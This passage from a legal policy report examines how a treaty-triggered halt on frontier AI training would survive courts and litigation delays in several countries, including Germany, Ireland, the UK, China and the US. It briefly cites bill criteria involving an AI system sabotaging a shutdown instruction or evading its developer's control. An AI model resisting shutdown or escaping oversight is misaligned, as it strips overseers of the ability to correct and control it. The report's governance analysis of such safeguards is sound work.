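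The Danish Supreme Court explained in its 2013 judgment on the Lisbon Treaty that a transfer wider than section 20 allows requires a constitutional amendment. According to *The Danish Lisbon Judgment*, Denmark had approved that treaty by the ordinary procedure, and the citizens who sued over this lost. An AI treaty would therefore be harder to approve in Denmark than in Germany, but perhaps easier to operate afterwards. If the Danish statute clearly let the network lower the compute limit within a stated range, parliament would probably not have to vote on each reduction.

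### Ireland: a treaty blocked and then rescued by statute

The Irish rule about referendums comes from *Crotty v. An Taoiseach* (1987). Raymond Crotty sued to stop Ireland from ratifying the Single European Act, which expanded the European Community's powers. The Supreme Court accepted the changes to Community law because they stayed within the aims that voters had approved when Ireland joined. By three votes to two, it rejected the section on foreign policy, in which governments promised to consult one another and work towards common positions. The majority held that the government may conduct foreign policy but may not give up its freedom to set that policy. Voters amended the constitution that May, and Ireland then ratified the treaty.

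A broad reading of *Crotty* would require a referendum on almost any treaty that tied Irish policy to later decisions by outsiders. In *Pringle v. Government of Ireland* (2012), however, the Supreme Court upheld the euro area's rescue fund, under which Ireland had agreed to a defined policy and a maximum contribution. A halt with a fixed compute limit and a defined danger looks more like the rescue fund, while a promise to take whatever measures the network recommends would be much closer to the foreign policy section in *Crotty*.

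*Costello v. Government of Ireland* (2022) concerned CETA, the EU–Canada trade agreement that also came before the German court. Patrick Costello, a Green Party member of the lower house, objected to its investment tribunals, which can order a state to compensate a foreign investor. The Irish constitution reserves the administration of justice to Irish courts. Doyle notes in *Constitutional Identity, Legal Autonomy, and Sovereignty* that all seven judges wrote judgments and that the majority differed from issue to issue.

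Ireland's Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that the country could not ratify CETA as Irish law stood. According to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Supreme Court Blocks Ireland Ratifying CETA* (2023), the decisive point was that awards made by CETA's tribunals would be almost automatically enforceable in Ireland. Justice Elizabeth Dunne reasoned that this brought an award back from the international level into the domestic legal system. Two of the dissenters thought enforceability was irrelevant to whether the tribunals were doing the work of Irish courts.

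The judges then held by six votes to one that parliament could fix the defect by amending the Arbitration Act 2010, as Transnational Dispute Management's *Costello v The Government of Ireland* (2022) records. Ireland would therefore not need a referendum. Justice Gerard Hogan proposed letting the High Court refuse to enforce an award that would compromise fundamental principles of the Irish constitution or Ireland's duties under EU law.

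The legal fix took more than three and a half years. In June 2026 the President signed the Arbitration (Amendment) Act, which creates a new procedure for enforcing such awards and specifies safeguards, according to the Government of Ireland's *Arbitration (Amendment) Bill signed into law* (2026). The foreign minister, Helen McEntee, said she now intended to proceed with ratifying CETA. In December 2025 Ireland was one of ten EU states that had not ratified it, according to a parliamentary briefing, the Oireachtas' *Bill Digest of the Arbitration (Amendment) Bill 2025* (2025).

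*Costello* suggests how an Irish court might approach a direct trigger. The majority objected to an outside decision that took effect in Ireland almost automatically, and most of them were satisfied once an Irish judge could refuse to enforce it. The case is not a direct precedent for a halt, because experts who assess a model are not settling a legal dispute between two parties.

### The United Kingdom: no constitutional bar

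British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for giving away too much power. A simple majority in Parliament could pass a law under which a foreign body's finding would make AI training illegal the next day.

The UK Parliament is now considering something similar for EU rules. The *European Partnership Bill*, introduced on 26 November 2026, would carry out two draft agreements with the EU, on food and agricultural standards and on emissions trading. Ministers could write regulations that put an EU rule into British law. They could also designate an EU instrument, which would then have effect in the United Kingdom "as amended, or otherwise modified, from time to time", unless the regulations provided otherwise. Once a minister had designated a food regulation, the EU could change what a British company must do without another British decision. That goes beyond a direct trigger for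 a halt, because the EU could rewrite the rule as well as decide when it applies.

On 7 December the House of Commons approved the Bill in principle by 397 votes to 116, as James, Meakin-Durrant and Taylor reported in *MPs back Andy Burnham's new EU deal* (2026). The Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, called it a "Trojan horse" that would surrender the control Britain had voted to take back. Public Law for Everyone's *"Dynamic alignment" with EU rules* (2026), written before the Bill appeared, had already answered this kind of objection by arguing that Parliament would be exercising its sovereignty in passing such a law, because it could amend or repeal the law at any time. The post said ministers would probably adopt each EU change themselves, but argued that even automatic changes would not be new, since EU law had worked that way while Britain was a member.

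This is a good answer to the legal objection, but repeal could be expensive. Under the draft agreements, the EU may take "appropriate temporary measures" if Britain refuses a new rule (Fella, *UK–EU SPS and ETS agreements*, 2026). If Britain ended the food agreement within ten years, it would normally have to pay the EU's costs of restoring border checks. Britain could comment on future EU rules but not vote on them. The House of Lords European Affairs Committee's *Dynamic alignment* (2026) calls the arrangement a fundamental change that will demand more scrutiny from Parliament. The Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, wants the ministers' powers drawn as narrowly as possible.

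British judges can still limit a trigger when they interpret the powers Parliament has given ministers. In *Ahmed v. HM Treasury* (2010), the UK Supreme Court considered orders made under the United Nations Act 1946, which lets ministers do what is "necessary or expedient" to apply certain Security Council decisions. One order froze the assets of anyone a UN committee had listed as linked to Al-Qaida or the Taliban. This was a direct trigger, since a UN listing took effect in the UK without any British decision about the person.

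The judges quashed that part of the order because it denied listed people an effective way to challenge the freeze in court, which the general words of the 1946 Act did not authorise ministers to do. They also quashed a separate order against terrorist suspects, but two weeks later Parliament passed a statute that kept those freezes in force. A British halt law that relied on a vague power to "implement the treaty" could be challenged on the same ground. If an Act of Parliament itself specified the finding, the banned training and the penalty, a company could argue little except that the halt breached its human rights. Even then, a court could declare the Act incompatible with those rights but could not set it aside.

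### China: no court to hear the objection

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify important treaties. It has about 170 members and exercises most of the legislature's powers between the annual sessions of the full congress. The President then ratifies the treaty in accordance with the committee's decision. In practice, the leaders of the Communist Party would decide whether China accepted a halt.

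China's Foreign Relations Law of 2023 provides that treaties must not contravene the constitution. But the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress interprets the constitution and supervises its enforcement, so the body that approved the treaty would judge any constitutional objection to it. Courts cannot annul a national statute.

A 2003 case shows how little freedom judges have even when only provincial rules are at stake. In a contract dispute between two seed companies in Henan province, Judge Li Huijuan ruled that provincial rules on seed prices were invalid where they conflicted with a national law. Officials of the provincial legislature condemned the ruling as a serious violation and demanded action against those responsible, and Li nearly lost her post. A judge who blocked a halt approved by the national leadership would take a far greater risk.

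The 2023 law also contains a model for a confirmed trigger. When the UN Security Council adopts binding sanctions, the foreign ministry publishes a notice, and organisations and individuals in China must comply. China can veto any Security Council sanctions, but it would have no veto on an AI council that decided by majority. Chinese leaders might well reject majority voting for political reasons, but their constitution would not stop them from accepting it.

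### What this means for a treaty between China and the United States

If an American court struck down the halt law, the United States would be in breach of the treaty, while Chinese laboratories would still be under an order that no court would lift. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a serious enough breach would let China suspend its own obligations towards the United States. The American ruling could therefore lead to the end of the halt in both countries.

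The treaty therefore has to suit American constitutional law much more than Chinese law. China could adopt a direct trigger with almost no legal risk at home, but it would gain little from an American one that failed in court. The two countries need not use the same design. The treaty could require each to stop the same training by the same deadline, and let the United States do so through an order by the Secretary of Commerce. Chinese negotiators might still suspect that an administration that regretted the treaty could escape it by defending the halt law half-heartedly in court. They would have good reason to insist that Congress pass the law before China ratified.

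American negotiators would have the opposite worry. If no Chinese court can block a halt, none is likely to enforce one against the government's wishes either. Officials with the power to close every laboratory overnight could also quietly let one reopen, and competitors and campaign groups could not expect a judge to intervene. A secret exemption would be harder to arrange in the United States, where rival companies could sue and journalists could read the court files. Senators would probably demand inspections of Chinese data centres before voting for the treaty, because they could not rely on Chinese courts to expose a violation.

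## How long could litigation hold up a halt?

A German lawsuit would probably come before ratification, because any voter can ask the Federal Constitutional Court to stop a treaty as soon as parliament has approved it. Past cases suggest that the court's review could take three weeks to three years, but waiting might do little harm at that stage. The most serious American lawsuits would come after the halt was triggered, because hardly anyone could prove an injury before then. American judges would probably leave the halt in force while they considered a challenge, but a company that won an early order against it could go on training during the emergency.

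### Germany: a challenge before ratification

A voter can file a complaint once both chambers have voted, without waiting for the Federal President to sign the approval act. Challengers of ordinary statutes normally have to wait for the signature. The court makes an exception for treaties because ratification binds Germany to other states, and a later judgment could not release it. A party's group in the Bundestag can also sue to defend parliament's rights.

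The court often doesn't need to order anything. It asks the President not to sign yet, and the President normally agrees.

| Case | Parliament finished voting | Court decided | Wait | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon Treaty | 23 May 2008 | 30 June 2009 | 13 months | Germany ratified on 25 September 2009, after 16 months |
| Euro rescue fund | 29 June 2012 | 12 September 2012 | 75 days | The fund's treaty took effect on 27 September, almost three months late |
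| Unified Patent Court, first act | 31 March 2017 | 13 February 2020 | Over 34 months | Act void, so parliament had to vote again |
| Unified Patent Court, second act | 18 December 2020 | 23 June 2021 | 6 months | Challenge failed, and the patent court opened on 1 June 2023 |
| EU recovery fund | 26 March 2021 | 15 April 2021 | 20 days | The President signed on 23 April |

The Lisbon figure includes the 87 days after the judgment in which parliament corrected the statute that the Federal Constitutional Court had faulted. Germany's delay did not hold up the treaty, because Irish voters had rejected it in June 2008 and the Czech president did not sign it until November 2009. It did not hold up the recovery fund either, because several other countries were still ratifying when Germany finished. But the euro rescue fund could not start without Germany, which held about 27% of its capital, because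 members holding 90% had to ratify. The other governments had to wait for the German judges during a debt crisis.

The longest delay arose because the Bundestag approved the Unified Patent Court, which hears patent disputes for a group of EU states, without the required two-thirds majority. The vote in March 2017 was unanimous, but only about 35 members were present. Ingve Stjerna, a lawyer in Düsseldorf, filed a constitutional complaint as a voter. Germany's Constitutional Court held, by five votes to three, that giving judicial power to the new court changed the content of the Basic Law, so two-thirds of all members had to approve it. Parliament voted again with the necessary majority, and opponents sued again. Britain's withdrawal from the project also caused delay, but the patent court could not open without Germany.

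When someone asks for an interim order, the judges usually don't consider who is right, unless the complaint is inadmissible or clearly unfounded. They compare the consequences of refusing the order if the complaint later succeeds with the consequences of granting it if the complaint later fails. They apply a strict standard when an order would stop a statute or affect foreign policy. With treaties, they often also take a first look at the merits, because Germany might not be able to undo its ratification.

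The judges allowed Germany to ratify the euro rescue fund on condition that its liability could not exceed €190 billion without its agreement. In the recovery fund case, they thought a long delay could defeat the fund's purpose of helping economies after the pandemic, and that this would do more harm than starting a scheme that later proved unlawful. They made no such comparison in the first patent court case because the President had agreed to wait, so nobody had to decide whether a delay of nearly three years was justified.

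The first patent court case is the more worrying precedent for a conditional AI treaty. The treaty would not stop any training on the day Germany ratified it, so the government would find it hard to argue that a few months' delay mattered. If a finding seemed close, the case would be more like the one over the recovery fund, and the judges would probably decide within weeks. Even a slow German case need not hold up the other parties, unless the treaty could not take effect until Germany ratified it.

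### Germany: a challenge after the trigger

If the Federal Constitutional Court had already upheld the treaty, a company would focus its challenge on the finding, the minister's order or the penalty. It might be too late to challenge the halt law directly, since a complaint against a statute must normally come within a year of its entry into force. The company could still sue in the ordinary courts, and a judge who thought the statute unconstitutional would have to refer it to the Constitutional Court.

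Ordinary administrative law could be a bigger obstacle to a halt than the constitution. When a company challenges an order addressed to it, the challenge normally suspends the order until a court rules, unless a statute excludes the suspension or the authority orders immediate enforcement. A halt law that did not address this could let a laboratory resume training just by filing a challenge. If the order did apply immediately, the laboratory would have to persuade a judge that its interests outweighed the public's to have it suspended.

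Germany had a domestic law with a direct trigger during the pandemic. Under the "federal emergency brake" of April 2021, a night curfew and other restrictions took effect automatically, without a minister's approval, in any district that for three days in a row had a seven-day total of more than 100 new infections per 100,000 residents. On 5 May the Federal Constitutional Court refused to suspend the curfew. It upheld the restrictions that November, after they had expired, so litigation did not delay them. A German agency counted the infections, and judges might be less willing to accept a foreign panel's opinion about risk. But the case suggests that they would hesitate to suspend a safety measure before they had studied it.

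### The United States: few plaintiffs before the trigger

Federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury or soon will. A voter who complains that Congress gave away too much power has no such injury, so a case like Stjerna's would fail immediately. Individual members of Congress usually cannot sue either. The Senate could therefore approve the treaty, and the President could ratify it, with almost no risk that the courts would delay them.

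A company would have a better case once Congress passed the halt law, but it might still lose. The company could argue that investors were already refusing to pay for data centres that might have to stand idle. A judge might well dismiss the case as premature because the finding that triggers the halt could be years away or might never come. Companies could sue over a default ban immediately, because it would already bind them.

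An early dismissal would please the government but leave the constitutional question open. German judges would probably rule on the treaty before the matter became urgent, but American judges might not consider a direct trigger until the day after the experts announced that AI had become too dangerous.

### What a company must prove to keep training

A company that wanted to continue the halted work during its lawsuit would ask for a preliminary injunction, a temporary court order against enforcement. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), it must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that the order is in the public interest. The plaintiffs in *Winter* had won limits on naval sonar exercises that could injure whales. The Supreme Court lifted the limits under review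 because it gave great weight to senior officers' view that the Navy needed realistic training.

If the company won its injunction, the government would ask a higher court for a stay, which suspends a ruling during an appeal. The test is similar to the one for an injunction. The government must make a strong showing that it will win the appeal and prove that it would suffer irreparable harm without the stay. The judges also consider harm to others and the public interest.

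Both sides could make a strong argument about harm. A laboratory that loses six months to a foreign competitor cannot get that time back, and it can rarely recover damages from the federal government for an unconstitutional law. The government would say that losing control of a model is at least as irreversible. It could also say that blocking a statute passed by the people's representatives is itself "a form of irreparable injury", a phrase repeated in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025). Since neither side would clearly win on harm, much would depend on who seemed likely to win the case. That question favours the government under a confirmed trigger, but the answer is much less certain under a direct one.

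### What changed in *Trump v. CASA*

*CASA* arose from President Trump's order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States. Several judges had blocked the order with universal injunctions, which stop the government from applying a policy to anyone, including people who have not sued. In June 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court held, six to three, that such injunctions probably exceed the power Congress has given federal courts. A judge may still give the plaintiffs complete relief, but others may benefit only incidentally.

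*Trump v. CASA* has reduced nationwide injunctions less than many people expected. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) counted 34 cases with nationwide injunctions in the first five months of Trump's second term. A year after *CASA*, 14 of those injunctions were still in force, and judges had issued new ones in 16 further cases, usually explaining that the plaintiffs needed broad relief. *CASA* did not limit class actions or decide whether courts may set aside an agency's rule for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies act.

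*CASA* would give a halt little protection because so few companies train frontier models. The ruling makes litigation harder for millions of scattered people, but half a dozen rich laboratories could each sue and get an order covering its own training. If only one succeeded, it could keep training while its competitors had to stop, which would give them even more reason to sue.

The design of the trigger affects how far a ruling would reach. Arnold & Porter's *Challenging Federal Government Actions After Trump v. CASA* (2025) expects *CASA* to matter most for presidential orders that take effect by themselves, because the Administrative Procedure Act may not cover them. A direct trigger would similarly involve no agency decision for a judge to set aside. Under a confirmed trigger, the Secretary of Commerce's order would be an agency action, so one judge might be able to cancel it for every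 laboratory. The confirmed trigger is therefore safer against a delegation claim but more exposed to this kind of ruling. That exposure might not last, because in October 2026 the government asked the justices to decide whether courts can cancel agency actions this way, in a petition listed on Supreme Court Report's *Department of Health and Human Services v. Texas Medical Association*.

Narrow injunctions also make it easier for the government to lose on purpose. The Congressional Research Service notes that an administration facing only a limited order may choose not to appeal, so that it can keep enforcing an illegal policy against everyone else. With a halt, an administration that disliked the treaty could accept defeat against one favoured laboratory and tell its treaty partners that the courts had left it no choice.

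### TikTok, tariffs and racehorses

Congress passed the TikTok law in April 2024. It banned companies from distributing or maintaining the app in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, gave up control. The ban began 270 days later, on 19 January 2025, so the courts had time to rule first. The D.C. Circuit rejected the companies' challenge in December. On 16 December they asked the Supreme Court for an emergency injunction. The Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* explains that the justices treated the request as a petition for full review. They heard the case on 10 January and upheld the law on 17 January, 32 days after the request and two days before the ban began.

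The litigation therefore did not delay the ban. In 2020, by contrast, President Trump tried to restrict TikTok under the 1977 emergency powers law, and federal courts blocked the restrictions before they took effect because they went beyond what that law allowed. The U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) describes both episodes.

The President then delayed the ban. TikTok shut down in the United States after the ruling but was back almost immediately, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025). Trump took office the day after the ban began and told the Justice Department not to enforce it. He renewed that instruction for about a year, until a deal for TikTok's American business closed. A President could delay a halt law in the same way, even if every judge upheld it.

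In the tariff case, the government kept enforcing a measure that courts had already found unlawful. The Court of International Trade ruled against the emergency tariffs on 28 May 2025, but an appeals court suspended that ruling the next day, according to Pierce Atwood's *Federal Trade Court Rules Trump Lacks Authority for Tariffs Under IEEPA* (2025). Covington's *The Status of Recent Legal Challenges to the Trump IEEPA Tariffs* (2025) reports that the appeals court extended the suspension on 10 June for the whole appeal. The tariffs ended only when the Supreme Court ruled on 20 February 2026, 268 days after the first judgment.

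By then importers had paid about $166 billion. Customs officials had approved about $23 billion of this for refund by June 2026, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The government was also citing *CASA* to argue that a court order on refunds should benefit only the importers who had sued, according to McGuireWoods' *As Courts Wrestle With Tariff Refund Cases* (2026).

The tariff case shows that appeal judges may keep a major economic policy running while they decide. But a laboratory would have a better argument for an injunction than an importer had, because the government can repay money, even if slowly, but cannot restore lost research time.

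The horseracing law is the closest of the three to a delegation challenge. In July 2024 the Fifth Circuit first ruled against the Authority's enforcement powers. On 19 September the Authority asked the Supreme Court to suspend the ruling, and Justice Alito did so temporarily four days later, according to TrueNicks' *Supreme Court Puts HISA Decision on Hold, For Now*. The full Court granted a longer stay on 28 October, with only Justice Jackson dissenting. The government had argued that Acts of Congress should presumptively remain in force until the justices can review them, according to Jenner & Block's *Racing on the Emergency Docket*.

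In mid-2025 the Supreme Court cancelled the Fifth Circuit's judgment and told it to reconsider. The Authority, known as HISA, announced that it "remains fully operational". The Fifth Circuit ruled against the law again on 11 June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal Horseracing Law Ruled Unconstitutional by Fifth Circuit* (2026). By then the law had stayed in operation for almost two years after the 2024 ruling.

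The stay is encouraging for a halt law, but less so than it looks. Two other appeals courts had upheld the racing law, and Jenner & Block points out that the Authority's rules did not govern any racing in the three states the Fifth Circuit covers. The stay also preserved a system that was already running, whereas a company challenging a halt would argue that training was the status quo and the government was trying to change it.

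### What else would the companies claim?

AI companies would bring every constitutional claim they could, including that the halt takes their property without the compensation the Fifth Amendment requires. This claim is unlikely to win an injunction, because the usual remedy for a taking is money. It would also be hard to prove, since the companies could still use their chips to do smaller training runs and serve existing models.

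A due process claim could argue either that the halt is unjustified or that the procedure is unfair. The argument that it is unjustified is weak, because courts require only a rational connection between an economic restriction and a legitimate aim (Mark and Scher, *Governing AI R&D*, 2025). The procedural argument is stronger if the government refuses to show the company secret evidence it relies on about a model. But when the danger is immediate, officials may act first and hold a hearing afterwards, as the Supreme Court accepted in 1981 for orders closing dangerous surface mines. A company that won on procedure would probably get a prompt hearing rather than permission to resume training.

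A free speech claim would give companies one advantage, because courts treat even a brief loss of that right as irreparable harm. They would first have to show that training a model is speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. A halt above 10^26 FLOP would limit computation regardless of what the model would output. The TikTok ruling suggests that such a claim would fail. The justices assumed that a ban on an app with 170 million American users affected speech, but upheld it because the ban's purpose had nothing to do with what people said on the app.

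The claim would be stronger if the finding depended on a model's outputs, such as its answers to questions about weapons. It would be stronger still if the halt law also banned researchers from publishing their methods. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a ban on publication as presumptively unconstitutional, and to allow it only against a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

None of these three claims is clearly more likely than a delegation claim to let a laboratory keep training. Delegation is probably the best constitutional argument against a direct trigger, because the Supreme Court has left the question open. A company challenging a confirmed trigger would do better to argue that the Secretary had exceeded the statute or skipped a required step. Agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and invite comments unless they have good cause not to, and Mark and Scher note that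 judges read this exception narrowly. In April 2022 a judge in Florida set aside the federal mask rule for public transport, partly for lack of good cause, and the government stopped enforcing it the same day.

### How much delay to expect

In Germany, a challenge before ratification would probably take one to six months if parliament had used the right majority. A dispute about the majority, or a court that saw no urgency, could extend this to three years. After the trigger, German courts would probably not delay the halt, as long as a lawsuit did not automatically suspend the order.

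In the United States, litigation would probably not delay ratification. It would most likely cause no delay after the trigger either, because a judge would refuse the injunction or a higher court would quickly suspend it. If a company won in the first court, judging by past cases, it could train for between a day and about two months. An appeals court suspended the tariff ruling after one day. In December 2024 a Texas judge blocked a law that made companies report their owners, and the Supreme Court lifted that injunction after 51 days. Two months could be enough for a laboratory to finish a nearly complete training run.

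In the bad case, the higher courts would refuse a stay and the company could train until the final judgment. That might take a month at the speed of the TikTok case or nine months at the speed of the tariff case. If the company also won that judgment, the halt could not resume against it until Congress passed a new law.

All these estimates come from disputes that only partly resemble a safety emergency. The TikTok law concerned national security, but it gave nine months' notice, and a trigger might give none. The tariffs and the racing rules involved no danger that could become irreversible within a few weeks. Such a danger might make judges more cautious about blocking a halt, especially if American officials supported the finding. They might be less cautious if respected researchers testified that the experts were wrong.

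Cases from the pandemic are closer comparisons, and in them American judges did not always defer to the government. In November 2021, the Fifth Circuit blocked the federal vaccine rule for large employers one day after its publication, while the virus was killing more than a thousand Americans a day. Another appeals court revived the rule in December, and the Supreme Court blocked it again in January. The rule was vulnerable because it relied on an older statute, a weakness that a halt law written for the purpose would not share.

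Courts may also become less deferential as a halt goes on. In May 2020 the Supreme Court voted five to four against lifting California's limits on church attendance. That November it blocked New York's limits by the same margin. The rules differed, and Justice Barrett had replaced Justice Ginsburg, but several justices also thought officials had less excuse for severe restrictions after months of experience. A laboratory that lost its first request for an injunction could try again a year later, when the danger was less new and the experts still had not lifted the halt.

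## How could a halt law be written to survive review, and at what cost in speed?

An American halt law would probably survive review if Congress listed the test results that count as dangerous, gave the Secretary of Commerce about a week to decide whether to order the halt, and sent every lawsuit to one court. The Secretary's freedom to refuse matters more than the lost week. In Germany, a minister could start the halt within days and the Bundestag could vote on it afterwards. A default ban would involve no wait, but legislators would have to pass it before the danger was evident.

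### The bills before Congress

Three bills before Congress in December 2026 would create the domestic part of a confirmed trigger, though none had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026) report that the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Congress would still have to link that power to the findings of an international network.

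The FRONTIER Act dates from 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), and Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. The July version has the most detailed emergency power. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend development of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

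Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so it would ban release by default but not training. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, one sponsor promised "targeted emergency authority" against models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The Secretary would get that authority almost at once, while most of the bill's other measures would take effect after 18 months. All three proposals lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to start again.

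The July FRONTIER text would need changes before it could carry out a treaty. Each order would name one developer and its models, so halting all training above 10^26 FLOP would take a separate order, with its own finding, for every laboratory. These orders would be the only way any federal official could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). If Congress passed that clause and the United States later joined a treaty, a laboratory could argue that the clause ruled out a general halt, unless the halt law expressly overrode it.

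### Criteria that a court can check

A halt law that sets measurable criteria addresses the objection that Congress or the Bundestag has left the real decision to someone else. The criteria add no delay once the international body issues a finding, because legislators have already set them.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a July bill in the U.S. House by Representative Ted Lieu, would let the government act only after an incident outside testing, such as an AI system sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut it down, or unintended conduct by a system that kills at least ten people or costs at least $100 million. A judge can check whether a death toll has been met, but a halt based on one would come only after people had died.

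The July FRONTIER Act would allow earlier action. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of certain kinds, such as the model evading its developer's control. The Secretary would have to forecast whether the harm will happen, and a judge cannot check a forecast in the same way as harm that has already happened.

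Test results lie between the two, since they can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt and a court can verify them. But Congress has no settled test to copy. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or AI systems improving themselves. The FRONTIER bill offers a partial solution. Before making a finding about a danger, the Secretary must apply any methods the Secretary has published for assessing it and explain the result in writing. The same rule in a halt law would let the tests improve without a new statute. If the German statute threatens managers with prison, it should describe the tests itself, because the constitution requires parliament to define crimes.

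### May the confirming official refuse?

Requiring a national official to confirm the finding answers the objection that a federal agency must stay in charge. The Commerce Department is the obvious choice because it houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main tester of frontier models. CAISI would presumably be the American member of the network. But Commerce also promotes American industry, so treaty partners might expect it to hesitate. Lieu's bill would instead use the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency. The actions the bill lists, such as cutting off users and shutting a system down, suit a model already in use better than a training run.

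If the Secretary may refuse to confirm a finding for any reason, the halt depends on whichever administration is in office when the finding arrives. A conditional treaty is supposed to remove that uncertainty. If the Secretary must confirm every finding, a company will argue that the network has made the decision.

Congress could narrow the Secretary's grounds for refusing a halt. The Secretary would have to order the halt within seven days unless the Secretary found, with written reasons, that the network's evidence did not meet the criteria in the statute. The cost of the halt, or the advantage it might give a competitor, would not be a valid reason to refuse. The Secretary would still make a real decision about the evidence, and treaty partners could be fairly confident that the United States would halt when the criteria were met.

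The design still carries some risk, because the FTC also had limited grounds for refusal under the original horseracing law, which the Fifth Circuit struck down. A government lawyer could answer that the racing Authority wrote rules full of policy choices, whereas the network would only report whether Congress's own criteria had been met. That answer is good if the criteria are specific, but if the criterion is "unacceptable risk", the network would be making a policy choice that the Secretary could not reconsider.

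The law must also specify what happens if the seven days pass without a decision. Under OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for federal legislation, as Khan describes it, a company could release its model if the government missed the deadline for evaluating it. Under Lieu's bill, by contrast, if a company asks the Secretary to reconsider a shutdown and gets no answer within five days, the request fails and the shutdown continues. A halt that began because an official stayed silent would in effect be a direct trigger, but if silence prevented the halt, an official could defeat the treaty without giving a reason. The safer course in court is to require an affirmative order and to make the Secretary explain any refusal to Congress and the treaty partners by the same deadline.

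### Starting provisionally, then renewing

A provisional halt lets an official act before the full case is ready. Under the July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), an order takes effect when the government serves it on the developer. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lapses after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it with a fresh finding. The developer can demand a fast hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order.

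This answers the claim that officials have shut a company down without hearing its side, and it adds almost no delay. It also avoids ordinary agency procedure, which Mark and Scher think may be too slow for AI. To be safe, the halt law should expressly exempt the order from the usual public notice and comment.

Expiry dates answer a different objection, that voters are living under a decision made by people who left office long ago, because someone in the current government has to defend the halt every few months. But each renewal gives the laboratories another chance to lobby against it. After the first 135 days, the Secretary would have to justify the halt again about four times a year, and a single missed renewal would end the American halt while the treaty still required it.

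A national halt order should therefore last as long as the international decision it is based on. In the treaty draft on the If Anyone Builds It website, the Executive Council decides whether to keep the Director-General's thirty-day changes, by vote if it cannot reach consensus within 24 hours. If the Council rejects a change, any American order based on that change should end too. Otherwise American companies could stay under a halt that no longer applied to anyone else.

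### Why one chamber of Congress cannot keep a veto

A halt law could not let the House or the Senate cancel a halt on its own, though members of Congress might want to make that power a condition of voting for a trigger. The Supreme Court ruled out such one-chamber vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Immigration law let the Attorney General suspend a deportation and let either chamber reverse the suspension by resolution. Jagdish Rai Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa, won a suspension in 1974, and the House reversed it the next year. The Court held, seven to two, that the House could not do this, because when Congress changes people's legal rights, both chambers must pass the measure and present it to the President to sign or veto. A resolution of both chambers that bypasses the President fails for the same reason.

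The Court removed the House's veto and left the Attorney General's power in place. A court could do the same to a halt law with such a veto, leaving the trigger in force without the control that had persuaded members to vote for the law. Or it might conclude that Congress would never have passed the trigger without the veto, and strike down both.

Congress can instead reserve time for an ordinary law cancelling the halt, with limits on debate so that a minority of senators cannot block a vote. This gives Congress little power against a President who supports the halt, because he can veto the law. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the national emergency President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the measure and the House failed to override him.

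An expiry date gives Congress much more control. Suppose a halt lapses after 135 days unless Congress passes a law extending it. Either chamber can then end the halt by declining to vote for the extension, and *Chadha* doesn't prevent this, because the original statute already fixed the end date. But a deadlock in Congress would also end the halt, even if most members wanted it to continue. Treaty partners would much prefer a halt that continues until Congress passes a law ending it.

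### A right to object or leave

The treaty could let governments reject a finding. Under the 1946 whaling convention, a government that objects to a rule change within 90 days does not have to follow it. This right to object gives elected governments the last word, which answers much of the democratic objection. But Norway objected to the 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling, and it still hunts whales. An AI halt could not survive an objection by the United States or China, because laboratories elsewhere would have little reason to stay idle.

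Starting the halt only after the objection period ends would also delay it by up to 90 days. Negotiators could avoid this delay by applying the halt at once and letting an objection end it later. In Germany, a right to object would not replace a vote where the constitution requires one, because the judges in the Lisbon case refused to treat parliament's silence as consent.

A right to withdraw adds no delay and helps show that the transfer of power is revocable. Withdrawal should require notice, perhaps six months, so that a government could not escape a halt by leaving on the day it began.

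### A fallback clause and a single court

Congress could try a direct trigger and specify what replaces it if it fails in court. It did something similar in a 1985 deficit law, which required the President to order automatic spending cuts determined by a report from the Comptroller General, the head of Congress's audit office. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down this mechanism because Congress could remove the Comptroller General, who therefore could not exercise executive power. The Court then applied the law's fallback, under which a joint committee would put the cuts to both chambers as an ordinary measure.

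A halt law could likewise provide that if a court strikes down the direct trigger, the finding goes to the Secretary of Commerce for confirmation. Congress would then not have to pass a new law during an emergency. To prevent a gap after the judgment, the Secretary should examine the finding from the day the network publishes it and issue a separate order in case the direct trigger fails. But if the Secretary is going to issue an order anyway, the direct trigger is nearly redundant. It would save a few days at most, and the government would have to defend it against a constitutional challenge that it might lose.

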